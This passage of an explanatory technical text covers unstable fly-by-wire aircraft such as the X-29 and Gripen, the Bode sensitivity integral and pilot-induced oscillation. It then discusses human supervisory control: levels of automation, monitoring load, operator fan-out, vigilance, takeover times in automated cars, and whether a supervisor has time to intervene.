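The X-29, an experimental fighter-sized aircraft with forward-swept wings, worked this way from 1984 to 1992. According to Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, its stick commanded a pitch rate during landing approaches and a load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight) in faster flight. The computer distributed each command among small wings near the nose and flaps on the main wings and at the tail.

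*Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) reports that pilots gave the X-29 excellent ratings in the landing pattern. But if they raised the nose slightly too early before touchdown, the aircraft floated and they had to push the stick forward, which most disliked. Gera found this tendency common to aircraft whose stick commands a pitch rate, so changing the dynamics can remove one difficulty but introduce another.

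Fly-by-wire also lets designers build aircraft that are unstable on purpose. Stein (2003) explains in *Respect the Unstable* that a conventional stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which wastes lift and adds weight. Making the aircraft less stable reduces both effects. The X-29's designers wanted only slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the point where lift acts moves forward as an aircraft slows down, so the X-29 was severely unstable in subsonic flight.

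Rate feedback alone cannot remove such an instability. An aircraft that is unstable in pitch behaves much like a balanced broom. If its growth rate is 5 per second, adding the rate feedback from the earlier example slows the growth to 2.1 per second. Doubling the feedback slows it to 1.2 per second, but no amount of rate feedback stops it. The controller must also respond to how far the nose has moved. The running total in the third step provides this response, because adding up the pitch rate gives the change in pitch angle.

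### Could a person have flown the X-29 unaided?

People often say that no human could have flown the X-29 without its computers, and they usually cite its static margin as evidence. Static margin is the distance between the centre of gravity and the point where changes in lift act, expressed as a percentage of the wing's front-to-back width. A negative margin means the aircraft is unstable. Gera gives almost minus 40 percent for the X-29, compared with minus 5 and minus 8 percent for two earlier unstable research aircraft.

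But static margin does not measure how fast a deviation grows. *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (Klyde, 2022) cites a study that put the static margin of the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer at minus 20 percent. The Wrights flew it by hand, though according to the study, it was barely controllable.

The time to double is a better measure. Gera puts it at 0.14 seconds in the worst case, which gives a growth rate of 0.693/0.14, or about 5 per second. At that rate, an uncorrected deviation of a tenth of a degree reaches 10 degrees in just over 0.9 seconds. The instability was much slower in other conditions, as Grauer's figures for the normal digital controller show:

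| Flight condition | Growth rate (per second) | Time to double | Crossover frequency of the automatic loop | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing approach | 1.5 | 0.46 s | 4.4 rad/s | 49° |
| Mach 0.7 at 20,000 feet | 2.9 | 0.24 s | 8.8 rad/s | 45° |
| Mach 0.9 at 8,000 feet | 5.1 | 0.14 s | 14.3 rad/s | 35° |

A growth rate of 5 does not prove the claim by itself, because it is below the limits for critical tracking with a stiff aircraft stick (6.7) and for balancing a short stick on a finger (about 6.8).

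But the aircraft is harder to control than either of these. Moving the hand tilts a balanced stick almost at once, whereas moving a control surface only begins to change the aircraft's rotation, so the pilot must supply lead. The X-29's actuators also added a lag of about 0.05 seconds. Even if a pilot with a delay of 0.15 seconds could supply perfect lead without slowing down, the total delay would be 0.2 seconds, and the growth rate multiplied by this delay would be 1.0, which is the theoretical limit. In the pitch control experiments that Allen and colleagues reviewed, the practical limits on the growth rate were 1.2 and 3.0 per second.

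The claim is therefore almost certainly right for fast, low flight but doubtful for the landing approach, where a skilled pilot might have kept control for a while. The flights never tested this, since even the X-29's backup controllers stabilized the aircraft. Stein says more carefully that nobody could expect a pilot to keep control without help "at least for very long".

The automatic controller had a much easier task because it acted so often, up to 40 times a second according to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft*. At a growth rate of 5 per second, a deviation grows by 13 percent in a fortieth of a second, but twelvefold in the half-second that a person may need between changes of direction.

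### The Bode sensitivity integral

Automatic loops have limits too. These can be seen in a loop's sensitivity, which is the error at each frequency divided by the size of the sway that the loop has to follow or cancel. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes nine-tenths of the sway. A value above one means that the error is larger than the sway, as it was for the fastest part of the input under acceleration control.

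In 1945 Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, published a rule about the sensitivity of stable loops. It concerns the area under a graph of the logarithm of the sensitivity, where reductions in error count as negative and increases as positive. With the later extension to unstable machines, the rule is:

total area = π × (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

The sum includes every growth rate in the loop and is zero if the machine and its controller are each stable on their own. In that case, reducing the error at some frequencies increases it at others by an equal amount on the logarithmic scale. If the machine is unstable, the increases must exceed the reductions, and the excess is larger when the growth rate is higher.

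Stein compares the control engineer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. Others call this the waterbed effect, because pushing one part down makes another rise. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy describe in *What's New is What's Old* how it affected SORCE, a solar research satellite whose pointing errors came mainly from noise in its star trackers. Much of the noise lay at frequencies where the feedback increased the error. Engineers halved the frequency range over which the controller acted, and the satellite pointed more accurately.

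Stein argues that no real machine responds as designed at every frequency. Above some limit, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, the structure bends, the actuators lag and the controller can no longer shape the response. The whole increase has to fit below that limit, so the controller can't make it harmless by spreading it thinly over very high frequencies, as it could in theory.

Stein treats a human operator as good for up to about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. If the controller keeps the sensitivity level over the whole available range, its smallest possible value is:

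smallest sensitivity = e^(π × growth rate / available bandwidth)

| Growth rate (per second) | A person (12.6 rad/s) | The X-29's automatic loop (40 rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 1.6 |

At a growth rate of 5, even an ideal operator would therefore turn every sway in this range into an error 3.5 times as large. The corresponding phase margin is only about 16 degrees, so small changes in the operator's gain or delay could make the operator lose control.

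A useful aircraft must also follow slow commands accurately, which raises the sensitivity at other frequencies. Stein assumed a growth rate of 6 and good performance up to 3 radians per second. This gave a peak sensitivity of about 1.75 and a phase margin of about 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45 degrees. Several teams had argued for years over why they could not meet it, and Stein thinks this short calculation would have prevented the argument. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement.

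Stein suggests from such results that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. If a person's bandwidth is about 2 cycles per second, or 13 radians per second, the rule limits the growth rate to about 1.3 per second, close to the lower of the two practical limits for pitch control. The bandwidth figure is rough, so the match is not strong evidence for either number.

Grauer checked the calculation against detailed models of the X-29. The integral held to four decimal places, and 40 radians per second was a suitable value for the available bandwidth. Stein had supposed that the hardware alone fixed this limit, through the bending of the fuselage and the computer's sampling rate, but Grauer traced it to the actuators and the control program. In one model, adding lead to the program raised the available bandwidth from 16 to 40 radians per second.

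The method worked less well for the X-59, a supersonic aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to make a quieter sonic boom. The aircraft's highest growth rate is 3.1 per second, about half of Stein's figure for the X-29, but its structure starts to vibrate at about 33 radians per second, also half the X-29's frequency, so the controller was not much easier to design. Estimating the available bandwidth from the hardware made the predictions too optimistic. The peak sensitivities made the aircraft look worse than it was, and Grauer found its actual margins acceptable. Grauer recommends the integral for understanding a design's limits, but not for setting exact margins.

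### Pilot ratings and added delay

Test pilots fly a defined task and rate the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale from 1 to 10, because a designer cannot determine from a phase margin whether pilots will find the aircraft acceptable. The pilot decides in turn whether the aircraft is controllable, whether adequate performance is possible with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean that it is satisfactory, 4 to 6 that it has faults that warrant improvement, 7 to 9 that it has major deficiencies, and 10 that the pilot will lose control during some part of the task. Military specifications use three similar bands, called Levels 1, 2 and 3.

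Each rating is a judgement about one task, so an aircraft can score well in cruise and badly in landing. Ratings may also be related to safety. In AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), John Hodgkinson linked a rating of 6 to a one-in-a-thousand probability of losing the aircraft, and a rating of 3.5 to one in a billion. This relationship is very steep for a subjective scale, and the work was still in progress, so the figures are more useful as a warning than as an estimate of risk.

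Fly-by-wire can worsen pilots' ratings of an aircraft by adding delay. The filters, calculations and actuators each take time, and their delays add up. For the augmented aircraft with a phase margin of 38 degrees, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay reduces the margin to about 20 degrees, and an extra 0.2 seconds reduces it to 1 degree. The pilot then has to respond more gently and accept larger errors.

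AGARD also records the experience of the Swedish manufacturer Saab, which fits this calculation. Saab's experimental fly-by-wire version of the Viggen fighter had only Level 2 or 3 handling because its delay was too long. For its next fighter, the Gripen, Saab sought Level 1 handling with a delay below 0.1 seconds, and measured 0.07 to 0.09 seconds in flight. The Space Shuttle had an effective delay of more than 0.25 seconds and began to oscillate during a landing test in 1977. Afterwards, its pilots had to avoid continuous control as far as possible and make brief, separate corrections.

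Gera reports that the X-29 had an equivalent delay of over 0.2 seconds, too long for Level 1, yet none of the pilots noticed a delay, even in close formation flying. This may be because engineers calculate the delay by fitting a simple model to a complicated aircraft, so the figure includes the effects of whatever the model leaves out. Researchers also still disagreed about whether to include the mechanics of the stick. A delay limit is therefore useful only if the designer measures delay in the same way as the people who set the limit.

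### Pilot-induced oscillation

In pilot-induced oscillation, a pilot's late corrections keep an aircraft swinging like the dot in the first example. Pilots often do not recognize it in flight, and several have reported feeling disconnected from the aircraft.

The term "pilot-induced oscillation" suggests that the pilot is at fault, and for years pilots were blamed. When the XF-89 fighter oscillated in 1949, the test pilot was replaced with a more relaxed one to solve the problem. AGARD's workshop concluded that the fault lies in the design of the control system, and some participants preferred the term "aircraft-pilot coupling". The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) also uses that term, partly because some losses of control do not involve an oscillation.

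Limits on how fast a control surface can move make the problem much worse. Suppose a surface can move at no more than 30 degrees per second, and the pilot's command oscillates at 4 radians per second. If the command swings 5 degrees to each side, the surface can follow it by moving at up to 20 degrees per second. If the command swings 20 degrees to each side, the surface would have to reach 80 degrees per second to follow it. Instead, the surface moves at full speed until it meets the command coming back, and only then reverses. It gets only about 12 degrees to each side and reverses 0.24 seconds after the command does, which adds 54 degrees of phase lag.

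This extra lag appears only when the pilot makes large, fast movements, so gentle test flights will not reveal it. The smaller surface movement also lowers the gain. This tends to slow the oscillation in a stable aircraft, but in an unstable one it can leave the automatic controller with too little gain to prevent a runaway. Klyde gives the example of the X-15 rocket plane, which oscillated severely during a landing even though calculations that ignored the rate limit had predicted good handling.

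Rate limits played a part in every catastrophic case that AGARD's workshop reviewed, but they are not always the original cause of the oscillation. *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting*, by Mitchell, Kish and Seo, cites evidence that many of the aircraft were already prone to oscillate. In such aircraft, a rate limit may turn a small oscillation into a loss of control.

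### The Gripen and the YF-22

The Gripen is unstable in pitch, and according to Stein its instability grows about half as fast as the X-29's. On 2 February 1989, a prototype crashed while landing in gusty air. Its control program made it very sensitive in roll, and small movements of its miniature stick could command full control. As the pilot fought the gusts, the control surfaces reached their rate limits. The aircraft oscillated in roll and then in pitch, hit the ground and rolled over, but the pilot survived. Saab had known before the flight that the design was sensitive but had not changed it in time.

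Saab reduced the gain, which also made the aircraft less agile. Later it restored some agility at low speeds. Tests showed that extreme stick movements could still saturate the control surfaces and cause a loss of control, but Saab judged the risk acceptable for a few aircraft flying under controlled conditions. It had worked out a solution for the production aircraft several months before the next accident.

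In August 1993, a pilot displaying the Gripen over a festival in Stockholm rolled sharply back to level flight. The control surfaces reached their travel limit, then their rate limit. The aircraft rolled further than the pilot expected, and the pilot reversed the stick, which saturated the surfaces again. The delay between the stick and the pitch response rose from less than 0.1 to about 0.8 seconds. A deviation growing at a rate of 2.5 to 3 per second becomes seven to eleven times larger in that time. The nose pitched up, and the pilot ejected 5.9 seconds after the trouble began.

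The YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, crashed in April 1992 after a low pass that had begun routinely. The oscillation started at 175 knots and 40 feet up, according to an *Aviation Week* article reposted in *F-22 Prang at NAS Fallon, Nevada*. AGARD reports that the pilot, Thomas Morgenfeld, raised the landing gear, which abruptly changed the gain of the control system. The nose dropped too far, he reversed the stick, and the control surfaces reached their rate limits. Morgenfeld thought something had broken. One workshop speaker said the pilot had been doing very little when the event started, so the trigger may have come from the aircraft.

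Both manufacturers were using modern design methods, and neither accident required a mechanical failure. Bachelder and Aponso's *A Theoretical Basis for Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling* still finds no reliable way to calculate how likely such an event is. AGARD's workshop therefore urged designers to search for problems with large, abrupt inputs and to assume that a pilot might fly that way.

One remedy reverses the actuator as soon as the command reverses, even if the surface has not caught up. The program then has to bring the surface smoothly back to the commanded position. In German flight tests, the method removed the extra delay and prevented an oscillation that occurred without it. Saab chose a similar solution, although it made the Gripen respond less to a sudden stick movement.

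### Depending on the inner loop

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot handles the outer loop, choosing where the nose should point, how hard to turn and what path to follow. The computer closes the inner loop that keeps the aircraft stable. This division works well because the computer can control faster dynamics than a person can. The X-29's inner loop crossed over at up to 14 radians per second, while people usually manage 3 to 5. But if the inner loop stops working, the pilot has to control an aircraft whose dynamics may be too fast for any person.

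The inner loop can fail when the control surfaces have no movement left for it to use. Saab described the Gripen's surfaces as having two competing jobs, stabilizing the aircraft and carrying out the pilot's commands. If the pilot's commands use all the available movement, none is left for stabilization. Saab compared this limit to an invisible cliff edge because the computer masks the instability until that point.

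Klyde tested a way to help pilots notice when they are approaching the limit of the control surfaces. When the surfaces fall too far behind an ideal response, the system pushes back on the stick and reduces the effect of the pilot's commands. In flight tests on a modified Learjet, combining the stick force with the reduced commands significantly reduced losses of control. The system helps the pilot stay away from the limit but does not give the surfaces more authority.

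The problem recurred after the prototypes, in 2004, when an F/A-22 crossed another aircraft's wake and began a growing oscillation. FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe* reports that the aircraft's tail surface was moving at its maximum rate but could not stop the oscillation. The aircraft landed safely, and an accident board blamed the flight control system, according to the U.S. Air Force's *flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005).

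Stein's example from outside aviation is the Chernobyl reactor, where at low power more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. Stein estimates from the final rise in power that this instability grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, slow enough for a practised person to control in a tracking task. In Stein's simplified account of the 1986 accident, the operators had disabled several automatic shutdown circuits and withdrawn most of the control rods. When the power began to rise, the automatic controller inserted the available rods at full speed, but they were too slow and too weak to stop the rise, even at this low growth rate.

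The computer, its sensors and its power supply must also keep working. Stein says even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, which is far too often for an aircraft that cannot fly without it. Designers therefore use several channels and let the majority overrule a faulty one. If each of three channels has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that at least two fail in that hour is about three in 100 million.

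That calculation assumes independent failures. A design error or the failure of a shared power supply can disable every channel at once, so the X-29's three digital computers each had an analogue backup with a simpler control program. In December 2004, a brief power interruption disabled all three rotation sensors on an F/A-22. The aircraft is unflyable without them, according to Air Combat Command's *F/A-22 accident report released*. The F/A-22 crashed on the runway at Nellis Air Force Base, and the pilot ejected.

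Designers can also limit how much depends on the computer. The Airbus A320 is fly-by-wire, but its airframe is stable. Stein explains that if all the electronic connections failed in cruise, the crew could keep flying and descend using a mechanical trim system, although a complete failure just before an automatic touchdown could still be catastrophic.

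## Moving the person from control to supervision

A fly-by-wire pilot still moves the stick to turn the aircraft, while a computer closes the fast inner loop. An autopilot does the steering as well. The pilot sets a height and a heading, watches the autopilot and takes over if something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, and people now use it for drones, reactors, trading systems and AI agents. While the automation works, the person's delay no longer limits how fast the process can be. But the person has to notice problems in a process they are not steering, and may have to take control at short notice.

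### What a supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea in the 1960s with William Ferrell, whose experiments had shown that people operating a remote arm with a delay alternated between moving and waiting. If every correction has to wait for a delayed picture, it is quicker to send a whole instruction and let a computer at the far end carry it out.

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. For example, a system at Sheridan's laboratory in the late 1970s could take a nut off a bolt. The operator planned the steps, then instructed the computer by putting the arm on the nut, pressing a button to record the position, and adding commands to grip, make a half turn and pull gently. The operator also set a force threshold. If the pull met more resistance than that, the nut was still on, and the arm turned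 it again.

The operator monitors the arm while it works and can intervene at any moment by pulling on the control stick, which returns the arm to manual control. The operator learns by using what happened to improve the instructions, and can save them for the next nut.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a scale for how much of a job the computer does:

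| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | At most, carries out what the person has decided |
| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Chooses an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Chooses an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
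| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | Decides whether to act at all, and whether to tell the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most when the supervisor is slow. Nothing happens at level 5 until the person responds, so a slow response only causes a delay, but at level 6 the action goes ahead if the person does not stop it in time.

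A common objection to the scale is that a single number doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital monitor that interprets a heart trace and a pump that delivers a drug at a rate the nurse has chosen might both score in the middle of the scale. But the nurse has to guard against the monitor misreading the trace and the pump delivering a dose that no longer suits the patient. The scale also leaves out speed, so it doesn't show whether a person has time to use the authority a level gives them.

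### How often a supervisor has to look

A person with several instruments can look closely at only one at a time. From the 1950s the psychologist John Senders studied how people share out their looks. In the simplest of his models, the person looks just often enough to reconstruct each pointer's movement. This takes two looks for each cycle of the fastest component in the movement, whose frequency is the signal's bandwidth:

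looks per second = 2 × bandwidth in cycles per second

monitoring load = sum of (looks per second × time per look) for all the instruments

The load is the number of looks needed per second multiplied by the seconds each look takes. If it is above 1, the person does not have enough time to monitor all the dials. Senders used six dials with bandwidths of 0.03, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48 cycles per second, which add up to 1.2. At the model's rate of two looks per cycle, the person needs 2.4 looks per second. If each look takes 0.4 seconds, including the movement of the eyes, the load is 0.96. Adding a seventh dial with a bandwidth of 0.1 cycles per second would raise it to 1.04.

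Even with a load below 1, two dials may need attention at the same time. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) therefore proposed treating attention as a queue, in which one instrument waits while the person reads another. They also suggested that the value on a dial affects when the person next looks at it, since the person can safely wait longer to recheck a pointer that is far from its limit.

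Senders tested the simple model on five people, who pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked more often at faster dials, and the rate rose nearly linearly, but each extra cycle per second added only 0.64 looks per second instead of the predicted 2. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated the experiment with 86 people in *Visual sampling processes revisited* (2018) and found a slope of 0.61. They also found that people looked more at pointers that were moving fast or were close to the limit, as the 1966 proposal implies.

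In *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023), the slope for 33 students was 0.47. The students' average results imply about 0.46 looks per second at the fastest dial, where the model requires 0.96, and 0.25 at the slowest, where it requires 0.06. They detected only 47 percent of the crossings, but the pointers crossed their limits about once a second, which is far busier than most supervision.

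The students relied heavily on peripheral vision. When the screen showed only the dial they were looking at, the slope fell to about 0.1 and detection fell to 31 percent. The slope also depended on the layout of the dials. It was 0.83 when the fastest dials were in the middle and 0.21 in the arrangement that required the most eye movement.

The load is therefore useful for warning of overload, but it predicts poorly where people will look. It may overestimate how many looks a supervisor needs to notice a limit crossing, because noticing one does not require reconstructing the whole movement. It also leaves out the time a supervisor spends thinking about what they have seen.

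### How many machines one person can run

A supervisor of several drones or robots has to act as well as look. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once. In its simplest form:

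fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone flies by itself for 100 seconds on average and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120/20, or 6. Six drones would fill the operator's time, but only if they needed help in strict rotation. If they need help at irregular times, some will have to wait while the operator deals with others. The table comes from a standard queueing calculation in which the neglect and interaction times follow exponential distributions.

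| Drones | Operator busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Drones flying by themselves, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 17% | 3 s | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 13 s | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 72% | 28 s | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 88% | 52 s | 4.6 |

The operator can run only four drones instead of six if the drones can tolerate an average wait of no more than 15 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that predictions of how many drones an operator can run have to include waiting, because a long enough wait could cause a failure. A drone also waits if the operator has not yet noticed that it needs help.

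*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to contradict this. In its simulations of robots surveying an area, the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out. The difference probably depends on what happens to a machine while it waits. In the table, going from six drones to eight still increases the number flying on their own, so a larger team gets more done if a waiting machine only loses time, but the safe number is smaller if a waiting machine can crash.

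The order in which the operator helps the machines also matters. In the same simulations, the machines covered ground much faster with a better scheduling rule than with first come, first served. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* reports that performance with real operators improved when robots signalled that they needed help. But people did worse when the display gave them one request at a time, in order of arrival, than when it showed the whole queue.

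### Watching for rare events

In studies of people running several drones, performance fell when the operator was busy more than about 70 percent of the time or less than about 40 percent. An operator with little to do may miss the rare event they are there to catch.

Radar operators in Britain in the 1940s were missing echoes on long watches, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth measured how well people detect occasional signals over time. In his best-known test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps, one a second. Occasionally it took a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second, and the rate changed little after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

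These signals were brief and easy to overlook, so the result is more relevant to faults that the automation cannot detect and so gives no alarm for. It does not mean that a quarter of supervisors would miss a loud alarm. Not every supervisor is underloaded, either. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed.

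### Why taking over takes seconds

Automated cars provide the best measurements of how quickly a person can go from supervising to driving. Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then alert the driver to take over. Takeover time runs from the alert, or from the start of that situation if there is no alert, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button.

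*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 2.72 seconds, a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels 91 metres, and a deviation growing exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, which a novice could control by hand, would grow fifteenfold.

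This is more than ten times the effective time delay in tracking, where the operator is already watching the error, has a hand on the stick and knows how the machine responds. A driver who has been reading has to notice the alert, look up, work out what the traffic is doing, choose between braking and steering, and get their hands and feet into position. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the alert.

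Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. The time budget is the time between the alert and the collision, or between the alert and the point where the automation reaches its limit. In experiments that compared a long budget with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. People who had to brake for a red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds, while people with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. Some of the extra time is useful, since drivers check their mirrors or adjust their seats. In several experiments with short budgets, drivers responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, so a short takeover time is not evidence of a safe takeover.

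A more recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), covers 100 articles and treats the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies that recommended a budget, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, which left a buffer of 6 seconds. Different test conditions could have changed the 6-second figure, because in eight of the ten studies behind it the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Another experiment compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a chosen rate. Drivers therefore seem to need several seconds after they first touch the controls, but nobody has established exactly how many.

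Nearly all of these experiments used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars, using reports from four manufacturers. But the drivers were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure describes a prepared supervisor better than someone watching a film.

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages leave out people who never responded at all, and they consider their results unsuitable for choosing a safe time budget.

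### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the person with whatever remains. This usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

The first difficulty is that skills fade without practice. An operator who has spent months monitoring may control the process less smoothly than one who steers it every day. Yet the automation usually hands over control in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal.

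The operator also needs an up-to-date understanding of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants often arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault exceeds what the automation can correct. The Gripen's control program, for example, masked the aircraft's instability until the control surfaces reached their limits.

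People are also poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work as evidence that even a motivated person cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may be unable to judge whether its decisions are right.

Bainbridge made an argument but did not measure how fast skills fade. Later evidence suggests that some skills last better than others. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing instrument failures.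 So a supervisor may still be able to steer but lose track of what needs doing.

### What design and practice can recover

The takeover delay depends partly on the alert and on what the driver is doing beforehand. Zhang and colleagues estimated these effects both by averaging the differences between conditions within the same experiment and by fitting a statistical model to all the experiments together.

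| Change | Time saved, within experiments | Time saved, combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding sound to a visual alert, or using sound instead | 1.4 s | 0.5 s |
| Adding vibration, or using it instead of a visual alert | 1.4 s | 0.35 s |
| Not holding a phone or other device | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Not doing a visual task, such as reading | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Having taken over once before | 1.0 s | not included |

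The combined model starts from an urgent takeover that lasts 2.15 seconds, so there is less time to save. The within-experiment figures for sound and vibration also come from five or fewer experiments each, so half a second is a safer estimate than 1.4 seconds of the time a better alert can save. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), which pooled 19 experiments, also found that people generally responded faster to touch alerts than to visual ones, particularly when busy with a visual task. Combining touch with other alerts could shorten the response further.

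Practice seems at least as valuable as a better alert, and it also addresses Bainbridge's concern about fading skills. But the one-second gain was measured in people who took over twice in the same experiment and had good reason to expect the second request. It doesn't show how they would respond after six months without a request. Bainbridge thought the most reliable automation might require the most operator training, because operators would get the least practice on the job.

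Another approach avoids the handover by keeping the person's hands on the controls. In haptic shared control, the automation pushes on the stick or steering wheel while the person steers, so each can sense and resist the other's force. The main risk is that they push in opposite directions. Span (2021), in *Effects of Look-Ahead Time in a Haptic Shared Controller for Preview Tracking*, had ten people follow a target under velocity control while the automation aimed at points different distances ahead. The forces conflicted least when the automation's look-ahead time was 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, close to the 0.70 seconds that van der El and colleagues had estimated for a person doing this kind of task alone. People therefore seem to work best with automation that looks about as far ahead as they do.

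The tracking error stayed low because people adapted to the automation. When the automation looked further ahead, it supplied more of the steering force and people supplied less. Skills could therefore fade under shared control too, if the person gradually leaves the work to the automation. Span's experiment did not include a failure, so it does not show how much faster someone with their hands on the stick would recover from one.

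### Testing whether a supervisor has real authority

A supervisor can prevent harm only if they can respond before it becomes unavoidable:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time before the harm cannot be undone

The limit on the right comes earlier than the harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 kilometres per hour when it alerts the driver to an obstacle 7 seconds ahead. The car needs 69 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. At its present speed it would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds, so the driver has to start braking within 4.9 seconds of the alert.

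In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarize, young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24. A driver with the average time would start braking more than a second before it was too late to stop. But if the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of takeover times, about one driver in seven would start braking too late. Some of them might still steer around the obstacle, but the calculation is optimistic in one respect, because takeover time ends at the first clear movement of the wheel or pedal, not at full braking.

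The analyst should therefore use the slow responses the job must allow for, not the average. Without an alert, the time to notice includes the wait until the supervisor next looks at the right instrument. If they look every 20 seconds, this adds 10 seconds on average and up to 20. A supervisor of several machines may also be busy with another one. The machine's response time belongs on the left-hand side too.

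Many methods of reliability analysis for nuclear power plants already compare the time an operator needs with the time available in an accident, as Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *ATIM*. Their model predicts the time needed by adding up the times for visual search, thinking, hand movement and interaction with the screen. On held-out data, its predictions were off by an average of 3.17 seconds. The operators in that test were following a written procedure to look up and check values. Someone diagnosing an unfamiliar fault would probably take longer, and the time would be harder to predict, so the comparison needs a wide margin in such cases.

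The same comparison shows whether a system really operates at its official level of automation. Suppose a level 6 system announces an action and waits 5 seconds for the supervisor to object, but the supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand the action. They can press the stop button in time, but they won't know whether they should, so the system is effectively at level 7 for any action that needs judgement. Extending the wait to 30 seconds would restore the supervisor's authority if the process can tolerate the delay. If it can't, the designer could make the action reversible so that the supervisor can undo it afterwards.

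## Whether tracking models apply to decisions and institutions

A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to understand an action is still faster than a central bank or a hospital board, whose corrections may take months. Only some parts of tracking models apply to such bodies.

The limits on delay and instability follow mathematically from correcting a process late, so they apply to any feedback controller, whether it is a pilot, a heating system or a ministry. The laws of human tracking come from measurements of trained people, who adjust until they and the machine together act like an integrator with a delay of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. A ministry could therefore face the same limits as a pilot without following the tracking laws.

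### A backlog corrected 90 days late

Suppose a benefits office wants to hold its backlog at 5,000 claims and adds staff when the backlog is higher. The staffing level sets how fast the backlog changes, so this is velocity control. Counting the claims, approving the money and training the staff take 90 days, so the office always responds to the backlog as it was 90 days earlier.

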